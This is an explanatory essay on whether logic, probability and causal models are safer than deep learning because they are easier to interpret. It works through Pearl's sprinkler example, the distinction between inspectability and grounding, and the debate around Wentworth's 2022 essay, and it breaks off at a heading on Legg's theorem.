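# Are logic, probability and causal models safer than deep learning because they are easier to interpret?

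## The model classes and what a safety advantage would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use models to predict and decide. A model is a procedure that turns inputs, such as a loan application or a camera image, into outputs, such as a recommendation or a steering command. Engineers can write a model in a form that people can read directly, as rules, probabilities over named variables, causal equations or a short program. These are called structured models. The main alternative is deep learning, which trains a neural network of many layers by adjusting its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its errors on the training data are small. Structured models are reputed to be more transparent than deep networks, and some researchers infer that AI built from them would be safer. Whether they are right depends on what "transparent" means and on what people could do with a transparent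 system that they cannot do with an opaque one.

Researchers call a model interpretable by design when people can read how it reaches its outputs without a separate method to explain it afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines such a model as one whose designer restricts its form to keep its reasoning understandable, using constraints that vary by field of use.

### Six kinds of model

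A rule system is a collection of if-then statements. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a simplified aircraft autopilot. If the nose sinks, one rule raises it, and if the plane tilts to the left, another rolls it slightly to the right. Real autopilots have more complicated rules, but an engineer can still look back over a flight and see which condition triggered which action.

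A decision tree arranges conditions as a sequence of questions. Did it rain? If so, the pavement is wet. If not, did the sprinkler run? If so, the pavement is wet, and otherwise it is dry. Each prediction comes from following one path through the questions.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every setting of its "parents", the variables that point to it. The standard example, which Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses, has five variables. The season influences both rain and the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season matters only through the water. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product of table entries:

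P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Four seasons and four yes-or-no variables give 64 combinations, so a full table needs 63 independent numbers. The network needs only 17 because of its missing arrows.

A causal model also predicts what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not. Pearl (2019) illustrates the difference in *Causality* with fire and smoke. An arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can represent the same probabilities. The arrow from fire to smoke implies that clearing the smoke leaves the fire burning only if it is read as causal. To make such predictions, a causal model gives each variable an equation, such as "wet = rain or sprinkler", and treats each equation as a separate mechanism that stays the same when someone changes another.

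A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two extra instructions, one that draws a random value and one that conditions on an observation. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a four-line example that tosses two fair coins, discards every run in which neither shows heads, and returns both results. Three equally likely outcomes remain, so the first coin shows heads with probability 2/3, a number not written anywhere in the code. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of programs, from scientific simulators in which every intermediate result has a meaning to abstract models that are by design much harder to interpret but still predict well.

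A neural network consists of units that multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and apply a simple function to the sum. A unit with two inputs, rain and the sprinkler, a weight of 1 on each and a threshold of 0.5 outputs 1 whenever either input is 1, so it computes the same function as the pavement tree. Deep networks stack such units in many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right name for these networks, because researchers understand the mathematical operations and can look at every weight. Researchers have trouble connecting millions or billions of numbers to the ideas they care about, such as why a network mistook a cat for a dog.

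### Rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement

Without the season, Pearl's example is a model with three variables, small enough to work through by hand. Rain has probability 0.2. The sprinkler runs with probability 0.3, whether or not it rains. The pavement is wet if either occurs, and dry otherwise.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | wet |
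| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | wet |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | wet |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | dry |

Adding the three wet rows gives P(wet) = 0.44.

Now suppose someone sees that the pavement is wet. This rules out the dry row. The remaining rows add up to 0.44, and the two with rain account for 0.20 of that. P(rain | wet) is therefore 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45, more than double the probability of rain before the observation.

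Next the observer learns that the sprinkler ran. Two rows are left, 0.06 with rain and 0.24 without, so P(rain | wet, sprinkler) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2, the same as the initial probability of rain. The sprinkler is enough to account for the water, so the water no longer counts as evidence of rain. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. If the sprinkler had stayed off, rain would have become certain. Pearl points out that, in general, two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known.

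Suppose instead that the observer wets the pavement by hand, with a bucket. The pavement is just as wet as before, but that is no longer a reason to think rain more likely. A causal model represents this by replacing the equation "wet = rain or sprinkler" with "wet = yes" and leaving the other equations alone, so rain keeps its probability of 0.2. Pearl writes such an action with a "do" operator, to distinguish it from an observation. If we put the season back into the model, seeing the sprinkler on suggests a dry season, and hence less rain, but switching it on ourselves suggests nothing about the season.

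Mistaking a correlation for a causal effect can kill people. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most, asthma patients would have received less of the care that was keeping them alive.

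### Inspectability and grounding

Inspectability is how easily a person can follow the steps from a model's inputs to its outputs. The pavement calculation is highly inspectable because anyone can check it by hand. Lipton describes a strict form of inspectability, called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.

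How well a person can understand a model depends heavily on its size. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions along every path has about a million end points, although any one prediction takes only 20 steps. A person can retrace a single decision in such a tree but can't take in the whole tree. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) similarly counts a network of one unit as simulatable, but not a rule system with too many rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares readable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them readable.

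Grounding is the link between a variable inside the model and the thing in the world it is meant to stand for. Suppose the value of "rain" comes from a moisture sensor on the roof, and a neighbour's hose wets the sensor. Every step of the calculation is still correct and easy to follow, but the variable now stands for water on the sensor, and the model's conclusions about the weather are wrong. Someone has to check the roof to find this fault, because it doesn't appear in the tables. The arithmetic never uses the word "rain", and the essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* bases its case against the supposed transparency of structured models on this fact.

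A recent formal definition of interpretability distinguishes inspectability from grounding. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) compare two ways to get from an input to a conclusion. In the first, the model computes its output and the user translates that output into human terms. In the second, the user translates the input into human terms and then reasons without the model. The model is interpretable to that user if both ways lead to the same conclusion for every input. They can differ because the model's reasoning doesn't match the user's, which is roughly a failure of inspectability, or because the translation is bad, which is a failure of grounding. Checking every input is infeasible even for tiny problems, since a ten-by-ten image of black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore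 look for a small set of concepts, variables that match human ideas such as "red", which together carry all the information relevant to the task. They call a translation sound when it attaches the model's symbol and the human word to the same objects.

### Hand-built and learned models

The pavement model is hand-built, meaning that people chose its variables, arrows and numbers. A learned model derives some or all of these from data. Every format allows both approaches. The autopilot's rules and the one-unit neural network above are also hand-built, and the network is perfectly readable. Algorithms usually learn decision trees from data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that the common "greedy" methods, which build a tree from the top down and then prune it, tend to produce trees that are less accurate and less interpretable than they need to be.

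An expert can draw a Bayesian network, and Pearl also describes algorithms that search raw data for the graph, including variables that nobody measured. Two graphs can represent exactly the same probabilities if they have the same connections and the same places where two unconnected variables point to a common third. If an arrow can be reversed without changing either of these, the algorithms can't determine its causal direction from the data alone. For example, they can't tell from data on just fire and smoke which one causes the other.

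Where a variable came from affects its grounding. A person who writes "rain" into a model has decided what the variable is for and can connect it to a rain gauge. When an algorithm adds a hidden variable because it improves the fit, the variable has no assigned meaning, and someone has to study how it behaves before giving it a label (a human name). A small hand-drawn Bayesian network and a large trained neural network therefore differ in both their format and the origin of their variables, and either may explain the difference in readability.

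### The common view in 2013

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, written in 2013 by Luke Muehlhauser, summarises what many people in the field believed about transparency, mainly to raise questions about it. Muehlhauser then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. On the view he summarised, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and being able to inspect the system allows further methods of checking. The view also holds that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, but that many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. This gives people who accept it a reason to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones easier to inspect.

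The usual statement of the case for decision trees and Bayesian networks is a passage, quoted by Muehlhauser, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). In its example, a bank uses a learned model to recommend mortgage applications for approval, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm has no access to applicants' race. Yet approvals of black applicants have been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the model is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. A decision tree or Bayesian network would be "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in poor areas or used to live in them.

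The bank example is a thought experiment, supported only by a reference to a textbook. It also relies on the variables already having a known meaning. The auditor knows what the address variable means because the applicant wrote the address on a form. If the tree had branched on anonymous quantities computed from the application, the auditor could have followed the path to its end without recognising anything there. Muehlhauser made much the same reservation in a footnote, writing that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no intuitive human concept is not necessarily any more transparent than a large neural network.

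The common view has still persisted. In 2021, Rudner and Toner found the existing tools for interpreting deep networks inadequate and suggested that the best option for now might be to use simpler, more inherently interpretable models wherever possible.

### Four tests at equal performance

A safer kind of model would help the people responsible for a system to find its faults before use, predict its behaviour on new inputs, prove that it has certain properties, or correct it.

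The bank's audit fails the test of finding faults before use, because the auditor arrives after the bank has turned people away and one of them has sued. The pneumonia model would pass if a doctor read what it had learned about asthma and objected before any hospital relied on it. Other branches of engineering already work to this standard. MIRI's post quotes a 1993 paper by Fox, who observed that strong design theories let engineers predict how a system will fail before they build it.

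Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat predicting a system's behaviour as separate from reading its mechanism. They compare predictability to the legal practice of following precedent, which lets people write contracts knowing how a court will treat them. Their account of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, shows that people can understand how a machine works without being able to predict what it will do. Its programmers could not predict its moves; if they could have, it would have played no better than they did. The programmers had good grounds to predict only that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

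Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Unlike testing, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but it guarantees only what the specification states. Muehlhauser lists flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers among the software that engineers have formally verified, in part or in whole.

Perhaps the most natural claim for structured models is that they are easier to correct. In Pearl's sprinkler example, one deletes the links to the sprinkler if it breaks, and the arrow from rain to wet if someone puts a tent over the pavement. The rest of the network stays the same, with no retraining. Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar operation for models that first predict named concepts and then compute an answer from them. A user who sees a wrong value for a concept can overwrite it, which changes the answer. But the repair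 must remove the fault without causing another, and the person making it must know what the altered variable stands for.

The four tests are of little use for comparing models unless the models do the same job equally well. The pavement model passes all four but cannot distinguish cats from dogs. If a readable model misses more tumours than an opaque one, that is itself a safety problem. Sources disagree about how often developers have to choose between interpretability and accuracy. Muehlhauser quoted a 2009 work by Nusser, which said that methods people can interpret well usually have limited predictive performance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* says instead that a designer who builds an interpretable model from the start should not expect to lose accuracy.

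Comparing models at equal performance also means considering size, since a harder job may need a larger model. Muehlhauser suggested that a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but his first question was whether this would still hold with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He noted that a person can at least query the network for the probability of X, which is not always possible with the rules. The query only works if the person knows how to express X in the network's variables. If the network was built by hand, whoever built it can identify the right variables, but in a learned network of 100,000 nodes somebody has to find them first, which is the difficulty Rudner and Toner describe in deep networks. Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface through which people inspect it, and whether categories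 such as "logic-based" and "Bayesian" predict transparency at all, given that either format can express a probabilistic model of the world.

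## The argument that meaning comes from grounding and not from format

Finding the right variables in a learned Bayesian network of 100,000 nodes looks a lot like finding them in a deep network. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it is the same problem. Wentworth's essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from Pearl's sprinkler network, which seems easy to interpret, and its argument has three premises:

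1. A model's calculations never use its labels. The code for the sprinkler network would run in exactly the same way if its variables had other names.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world.
3. Without the labels, connecting a variable in a logical, probabilistic or causal model to the world is the same problem as connecting a neuron in a deep network to the world. People are no better at solving it for one than for the other.

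Wentworth concludes that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than structured models. A typical success in interpreting a deep network would be finding a neuron, one of the network's units, that responds reliably and specifically to trees. The counterpart in a Bayesian network is a node labeled "tree". The label doesn't prove that the node tracks trees, so an engineer has to test the node just as they would test the neuron.

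The conclusion follows from the three premises. Commenters who objected to the essay rejected different premises, and their objections have different consequences for hand-built and learned models.

### The pavement model with random names

Take the three-variable pavement model and rename rain K7, the sprinkler Q2 and the wet pavement V9. The whole model is now:

P(K7) = 0.2, P(Q2) = 0.3, V9 = K7 or Q2

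A reader can still calculate everything they could calculate before. Observing V9 raises the probability of K7 to about 0.45, while setting V9 from outside leaves it unchanged. The reader also knows that K7 and Q2 are independent and that, according to the model, nothing else can produce V9.

But the reader can no longer act on these results or find fault with them. To wet the pavement, for example, they would have to know that V9 stands for it. Someone who reads "rain" and "sprinkler" may remember that some sprinklers have a sensor that turns them off in wet weather, in which case the two variables would not be independent and the model would be wrong. Someone who reads only "K7" and "Q2" has no reason to think of this. The same equations could also describe a smoke alarm that goes off because of either smoke or steam from the shower. Wentworth reuses Pearl's full network as a model of sleep,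 in which the season affects room temperature and exercise, these affect how well a person sleeps, and sleep affects how productive they are the next day.

One commenter added that names let people check each other's reasoning. For example, a person can argue that the pavement is wet because it rained, and that it rained because it is spring. Without names, the person can say only that the pavement is wet because node_129368 is near 1, which may be enough to predict a wet pavement but gives an outsider no way to check the argument.

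Someone has to observe the world to recover the names. An engineer could record the value of K7 and the weather every day and see whether they agree. Agreement on ordinary days would not prove that K7 means rain, because K7 might track clouds, or any water that lands on the roof. The engineer would also need a cloudy day without rain, and a dry day when somebody sprays the roof with a hose. The engineer could test a possible tree neuron in the same way, with photographs of trees, green walls and lamp posts.

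Another commenter proposed testing image-generating models more actively, by changing one internal variable and seeing which part of the picture changes. Wentworth replied that researchers can do this with neural networks too. Wentworth thought that in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the right change was usually a "low-rank" adjustment, which alters many weights together in a few coordinated directions, rather than a change to a single unit.

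So the same kinds of test work on both formats, as the third premise requires, but labels can greatly reduce the work. An engineer can test a labelled node against the one meaning its label gives, but has to search for possible meanings for an unlabelled one. With 100,000 nodes and 1,000 possible meanings, labels cut the number of pairings to check from as many as 100 million to 100,000. Labels save this work only if whoever wrote them had good reason to choose those meanings.

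### Earlier doubts about names and readable formats

Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language long favoured by AI researchers. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers who called parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL were assuming what they needed to show. McDermott suggested calling such a procedure something like G0034 instead, and seeing whether its author could still convince anybody that it understood anything.

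Wentworth similarly suggests that deep learning's lead may be lucky for safety, because nobody assumes they know what each unlabelled neuron means, while a node labelled "sprinkler" can make people think they know what it represents. Wentworth gives no evidence for this guess about how engineers behave, but researchers can measure by experiment how often named variables carry the wrong meaning.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, for example, can look up any symbol but will find only more symbols. *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* includes a chatbot's summary of the position that followed, which is that symbols get their meaning from non-symbolic experience, through the senses and movement, and that a system that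 only manipulates symbols has no such experience.

Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, which is a stricter demand than Wentworth's that people be able to find out what a symbol tracks. A sensor on the roof may be enough to meet Wentworth's. Harnad did not think symbolic programs had the advantage here, either. The 1990 paper suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the link between symbols and what the senses pick up.

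For a related reason, Lipton doubted in 2016 that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are always more interpretable than deep networks. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. To match their performance, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have processed so heavily that their meaning is no longer obvious.

The weights can mislead as well, even when every input has the right name. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) explains that when inputs are correlated, training can shift weight from one to another, and an input that ought to raise the prediction may end up with a negative weight. Suppose a patient's risk is 2 × glucose and that, on a suitable scale, body weight happens to equal glucose for every patient in the data. Then these three formulas fit the data equally well:

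- risk = 2 × glucose
- risk = glucose + body weight
- risk = 3 × glucose − body weight

A doctor who read the last formula might conclude that heavier patients are at lower risk. Real correlations are imperfect, so one formula will fit the data better, though perhaps only slightly. The problem gets harder to sort out with thousands or millions of inputs. KDnuggets accepts that deep networks may be harder to understand when there are few inputs, but it is not clear that they are less interpretable than linear models when data sets are large and inputs are highly correlated.

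### Labels from builders and labels from data

Ash Gray, commenting on Wentworth's essay, distinguished two aspects of a model. One is how its parts combine to produce an output, which Gray called "white-boxing" and which is roughly inspectability. The other is whether its labels correspond to the world, which is roughly grounding. Gray thought decision trees were much better than neural networks for white-boxing but that the two were more alike in grounding.

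One reply to Gray was that people ground the symbols when they build the model, by choosing each symbol to represent a concept and defining how that concept relates to the system's inputs. In the same exchange, Alex Khripin gave examples for the sprinkler network (*All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*). The season can come from a calendar, and the sprinkler's state from a landscaping schedule or a sensor on its valve.

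Philosophers of science have a similar view of how models come to represent things. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that on substantive accounts of representation, scientists link a model to its target through characteristic acts of interpretation. These acts are missing when someone applies a generic deep network with minimal theoretical constraints. If Kieval is right, a hand-built model starts with a connection to the world that a generic deep network lacks.

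This reply rejects the third premise, that people are no better at grounding structured models than at grounding deep networks. It succeeds for hand-built models. The person who fitted the roof sensor knows where K7 comes from and which sensor to check if its values look strange. They may be wrong about what the sensor detects, but they have far less to find out than someone who starts with a neuron whose meaning is unknown.

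Wentworth responded that even in large programs written by hand, variables drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. For example, a variable called "customers" may count accounts, so that a person with two accounts appears twice. Wentworth added that the problem is "much more severe" in automatically generated systems of the same size. One commenter asked how, if automatic generation makes grounding harder, deep learning could be no less interpretable than logic or probability.

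Wentworth answered that a fair comparison needs models that solve the same problems. A logical or probabilistic system can in principle do anything a deep network can, because in the worst case engineers could implement the network inside it. But people could not write the whole structure of such a system by hand, so it would have to learn, and its learned variables would not come with human meanings. The builders' reply works for hand-built models but fails for learned variables, so it doesn't help where people can't build a good enough model by hand.

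Another commenter thought that Wentworth should have blamed the "learning" in "deep learning" rather than the "deep". A neural network can be perfectly interpretable if engineers choose a meaning for every neuron in advance and design the weights to suit, but this involves no learning. The usual examples of readable models are also readable because people wrote them. This explains better than Wentworth's title why Pearl's network seems so clear. It also undermines the claim that format makes the difference, since it applies equally to neural and Bayesian networks.

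Critics also disputed the premise that labels contribute nothing to the model. One pointed out that data usually come with labels, even in deep learning. Removing them changes what the model represents, from a known process to an unknown one, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

Whether a structured format helps depends on the data. If a bank's mortgage model is a decision tree that branches only on the columns of the application form, every question in the tree is about a named column, even if an algorithm learned the tree. A deep network trained on the same columns creates intermediate quantities that don't appear on the form, so the structured format has an advantage here.

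With photographs the advantage mostly disappears. Each input has an accurate label, such as the red value of the pixel in row 40, column 12, but a decision tree that branches on thousands of those values does little to explain how it recognises a cat. If an algorithm adds hidden variables to a Bayesian network to summarise the pixels, the data provide no names for them. So this reply works for hand-built models and for learned models whose variables are all named, meaningful measurements, but not for hidden variables that an algorithm adds. Even a named measurement can mislead people, as the wet roof sensor does.

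### Tracing decisions without certain meanings

Khripin challenged the second premise, that interpreting a model means connecting its parts to the world. Suppose an engineer writes a tree detector that looks for green pixels. It will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn and winter, and anyone who reads the code can predict that before using it. In Khripin's view, the detector is interpretable but not robust. He thinks interpretability is useful because it helps people understand why a system might be wrong.

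Wentworth answered that the detector is not interpretable, at least not as a detector of trees, because its output does not reliably track trees, and that if we read it that way we will "shoot ourselves in the foot". Khripin replied that every system has a limited range of use, and that a tree detector can be perfectly usable even if it works only in daylight.

The two of them agree about what the detector does but disagree about the word. Even if we accept Wentworth's definition, though, the example is a problem for the argument. An engineer can discover that the variable called "tree" actually stands for greenness by reading the code, because the inputs have a known meaning and the engineer can follow the steps from them to the output. Inspection therefore reveals the failure of grounding without the engineer having to test the detector on photos of autumn forests. In a deep network, the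 engineer could follow the arithmetic from the pixels in the same way, but might have to follow billions of operations and still not recognise the result.

People can sometimes do useful work without knowing what the symbols mean. A commenter gave the example of recognising that part of a model computes a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer could replace that part with a standard, well-tested version, as they might when reviewing ordinary code, without knowing whether the signal was a voice or an earthquake.

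A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, complained that Wentworth's essay named no actual systems. The researcher gave two examples. The first was Osbert Bastani's work on approximating opaque models with decision trees. The first paper cited approximated a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and not a neural network, but the researcher then found another by Bastani that used a neural network trained by trial and error to choose actions. The second example was Deep3, a program-synthesis system that, according to the researcher, could match the best models of its day at predicting text one character at a time.

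A sceptic in the discussion thought that nobody could interpret a decision tree that approximated GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A person could trace any one decision through the tree, but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in new circumstances without running it. Prediction would be even harder if the tree solved problems step by step, with its own output as the next input. The program-synthesis researcher didn't know whether the methods had been scaled up that far, but considered the ability to trace a decision an advantage over neural networks. The researcher also said that the sceptic's complaint would apply to any large piece of software.

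Both are right about different uses. Tracing helps an investigator find which condition produced a bad decision, whether people wrote the tree or an algorithm learned it. The second premise is therefore too narrow, because it leaves out tracing, which is useful for safety. But a trace covers only one input, and people can predict little from it about what a large learned tree will do on the next.

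### Parts with stated jobs and known procedures

Engineers can also train part of a model to represent something that people can check. One commenter distinguished three ways a model can get its parts: people design them, engineers optimise each one for its own job, or training optimises them all together for overall accuracy. In a self-driving car, engineers can train one part to predict lane boundaries, compare its predictions with boundaries that people have marked on images, and pass its output to the parts that plan and steer. If they train the whole system only to steer well, no internal variable has to correspond to a lane.

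In Khripin's sprinkler example, a deep network receives the signal from the sprinkler's valve along with other data, and may learn to override the signal when the other data conflict with it. That could protect the network from a faulty sensor, but it may be hard for people to see when and why it overrides the signal. An engineer who writes the rules separately can also plan for a sensor fault that never occurred in the training data.

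The lane predictor is evidence against the third premise, because stating a part's job gives people both a proposed meaning for the part and a way to measure its errors. Low error on the marked images doesn't guarantee that the predictor will track lanes on a snowy road. A stated job helps with learned parts as well as hand-written ones, and the lane predictor can itself be a deep network. The benefit comes from dividing the system into parts with separate jobs, which engineers can do without choosing a structured format for every part.

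The same commenter mentioned another possible advantage of dividing a system into a causal model, a procedure that draws conclusions from it and a planner that chooses actions. If most of the computation goes into drawing conclusions and planning, the causal model may be much smaller than a neural network with the same performance, and use simpler concepts. The commenter warned that the division might greatly reduce performance. Engineers could recover some speed by training a neural network to imitate the slow procedure, but this would bring back some of the original problems.

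Bayesian networks come with such a procedure. Another commenter imagined researchers discovering that a neural network runs a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on a big Bayesian network hidden inside it. That would be a huge step forward in interpreting the neural network, even if the Bayesian network remained mostly uninterpretable. Engineers who use a Bayesian network directly already know which inference algorithm it runs.

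When the renamed pavement model's inference procedure returns 0.45 for K7 after V9 is observed, the reader knows that this number is the probability of K7 given V9, even without knowing what K7 is. A value of 0.45 in the middle layer of a neural network might represent a probability, a brightness or something nobody has a word for. The commenter also argued that such structure restricts the kinds of computation a system can perform, which leaves less room for dangerous ones and less for people to inspect.

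This is the strongest reply to the second premise for learned models, because the meaning of the procedure doesn't depend on who chose the variables. Wentworth called it a decent argument and accepted it at least in part. But Wentworth also pointed out that a neural network and a Bayesian network have basically the same structure if we leave out the inference procedure. Both are circuits in which each part depends directly on only some of the others. People who know the procedure know how the system gets from its model of the world to its answers, but they still have to find out what that model contains.

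Wentworth conceded more to the commenter who had distinguished the three sources of a model's parts, and "definitely" agreed that those distinctions would make a probabilistic model of the same system more interpretable, or let people handle a more complex system without losing interpretability. But Wentworth still held that the vast majority of the work is finding out how a model's internals correspond to the world, and that this central problem is basically the same for both kinds of model. The commenter agreed that for learned probabilistic models the difference was mostly one of degree, and wasn't sure that it was large. Refusing to learn the model at all would probably become a serious handicap.

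That exchange casts doubt on the essay's title, because if a probabilistic model is somewhat more interpretable than deep learning, then deep learning is less interpretable by the same degree. The exchange does not refute the claim that a learned model's variables still need to be grounded when the model has a structured format.

### Byrnes's comparison of M and N

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought that Wentworth's point was true and important but that his title was too strong. Byrnes considered it generally plausible that a probabilistic program would need fewer unlabelled parameters than deep learning to solve the same problem, perhaps far fewer. If the program needs 5 and deep learning needs 5,000, deep learning is obviously less interpretable. But if the program needs a trillion and deep learning needs a quadrillion, neither is interpretable, and saying that deep learning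 is worse would give the wrong impression, even if it is literally true.

In both cases the probabilistic program is smaller by a factor of 1,000. Someone who spent one second on each parameter would finish the 5 parameters in 5 seconds and the 5,000 in under an hour and a half. A trillion parameters would take about 32,000 years, and a quadrillion about 32 million. A large relative advantage in size therefore makes a small model much easier to read but barely helps with an enormous one.

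Byrnes suggested a more defensible title, "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too". Probabilistic programs today typically have a few parameters that people can interpret. Byrnes expected them to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data if researchers scaled them up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. This view is compatible with most of the replies to Wentworth, because someone who holds it can accept that hand-built models are easier to ground and that structure helps with learned ones, and reject only the claim that these advantages would be enough at that size.

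A researcher who works on probabilistic programming was more hopeful, and distinguished between whether a program's structure is readable and whether its names are. Researchers had already built systems that learn programs for drawing handwritten characters, or for describing trends and cycles in a series of measurements. These programs have a readable structure because people designed their building blocks. Language models might be able to supply the names, as they were starting to do for deliberately obscured code. The researcher also cited large hand-written simulators as evidence that complex models of the world can remain readable.

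Byrnes accepted the handwriting example, which refuted a slogan proposed by another commenter, Gwern, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes made only the weaker claim that such a model is too simple to be sufficient for AGI. A program that covered everything from the colour of tyres to methods for proving inequalities might be a billion times more complicated than one for drawing letters, and Byrnes doubted that its structure would stay readable. Byrnes also doubted that anyone could automatically name all the intuitions of a great physicist. Names from a language model would also be guesses about meaning, which somebody would have to test like any other label.

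Even perfect names might not help much. Nathan Helm-Burger, who summarised the discussion, imagined turning a deep network into a Bayesian network with a billion nodes, each correctly tied to the world and described in a few paragraphs of plain English, and thought people would still be overwhelmed. Helm-Burger guessed that this conversion would contribute between one and five of the 1,000 units of work needed to understand big models well enough to trust them with critical decisions. The example is a problem for Wentworth's second premise as well as for the advocates of structured models. Every variable in the imagined network has a known meaning, which is all Wentworth's definition requires, yet nobody could understand the network as a whole.

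The hope for structured models at scale therefore depends heavily on keeping M small. One commenter doubted that this was possible in general. They expected flexible probabilistic programs, whose number of parameters can grow with the data, to need about as many parameters as deep networks. On this view, M can be much smaller than N only if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in some physics experiments, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model extracts everything there is to learn.

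## How complicated a capable model has to be

Whether a structured model can be both small and capable depends on how much it has to know. Byrnes argues that it has to know too much. His example is tyres, which are usually black, though some aren't, and a black one stops looking black when muddy. A system that acts competently in the world needs this fact and a vast number of others like it. In a 2025 reply to Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Byrnes asked whether the source code of a readable AI would contain such facts.

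If programmers write facts about tyres into the code, it will grow so long and so full of exceptions that nobody can follow it. Cyc, a project that spent decades entering common sense by hand, is the usual example. If programmers leave these facts out, the code must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm may well be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, which is a standard example of an opaque system.

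Changing a model's format doesn't make it much easier to interpret, as Byrnes had already said of probabilistic programs. A causal graph with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be just as hard to interpret as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A much smaller model might be easier to study, but it could not hold enough knowledge. An average adult knows 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word to store everything that person knows about the thing the word refers to.

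Byrnes's argument is weaker for facts that people write down, because a long text can still be well organised. One critic of the view that capable models must be opaque imagined a chatbot as good as ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written by hand. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a routine that checks whether two words rhyme and a giant list of facts. Anyone could look up a fact in the list, even though the whole program would be too long to read. If someone changed "penguins live in Antarctica" to say Canada, penguins would then appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada.

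Writing down how to see is much harder. A former robotics developer challenged believers in hand-written AI to write a function that counts the palm trees in a high-resolution photograph, given as a grid of red, green and blue values. The function has to weigh a huge number of small clues against each other, which a list of facts about palm trees can't do. The developer expected that any function that could weigh them all would itself be a giant, unreadable array of numbers.

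The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had made a similar argument in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). Networks trained on images develop detectors for lines, then curves, eyes and faces, because pictures contain these things. Text can be about anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist. Because of this range of subjects, 1a3orn expected any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever it is made of. On this view, matrices may even be the easiest option to interpret, since the neurons in a brain fire at different times and would be harder to trace than a network that computes one layer after another.

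This is a prediction, and testing it would require comparing different kinds of model that predict the same text equally well. One interpretability researcher agreed that inherently readable alternatives looked doomed, but objected that the structure of networks causes its own problems, such as several concepts sharing the same units. Another commenter thought it extremely likely that some possible model is simpler than GPT-4 and matches its performance.

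1a3orn also argued that general intelligence probably requires large numbers of simple connected units, because it evolved that way in animals and engineers succeeded once they built software the same way. A commenter compared this to concluding from animals that legs are the most efficient way to travel. Animals have legs rather than wheels because a living body has to keep its moving parts connected.

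### Legg's theorem

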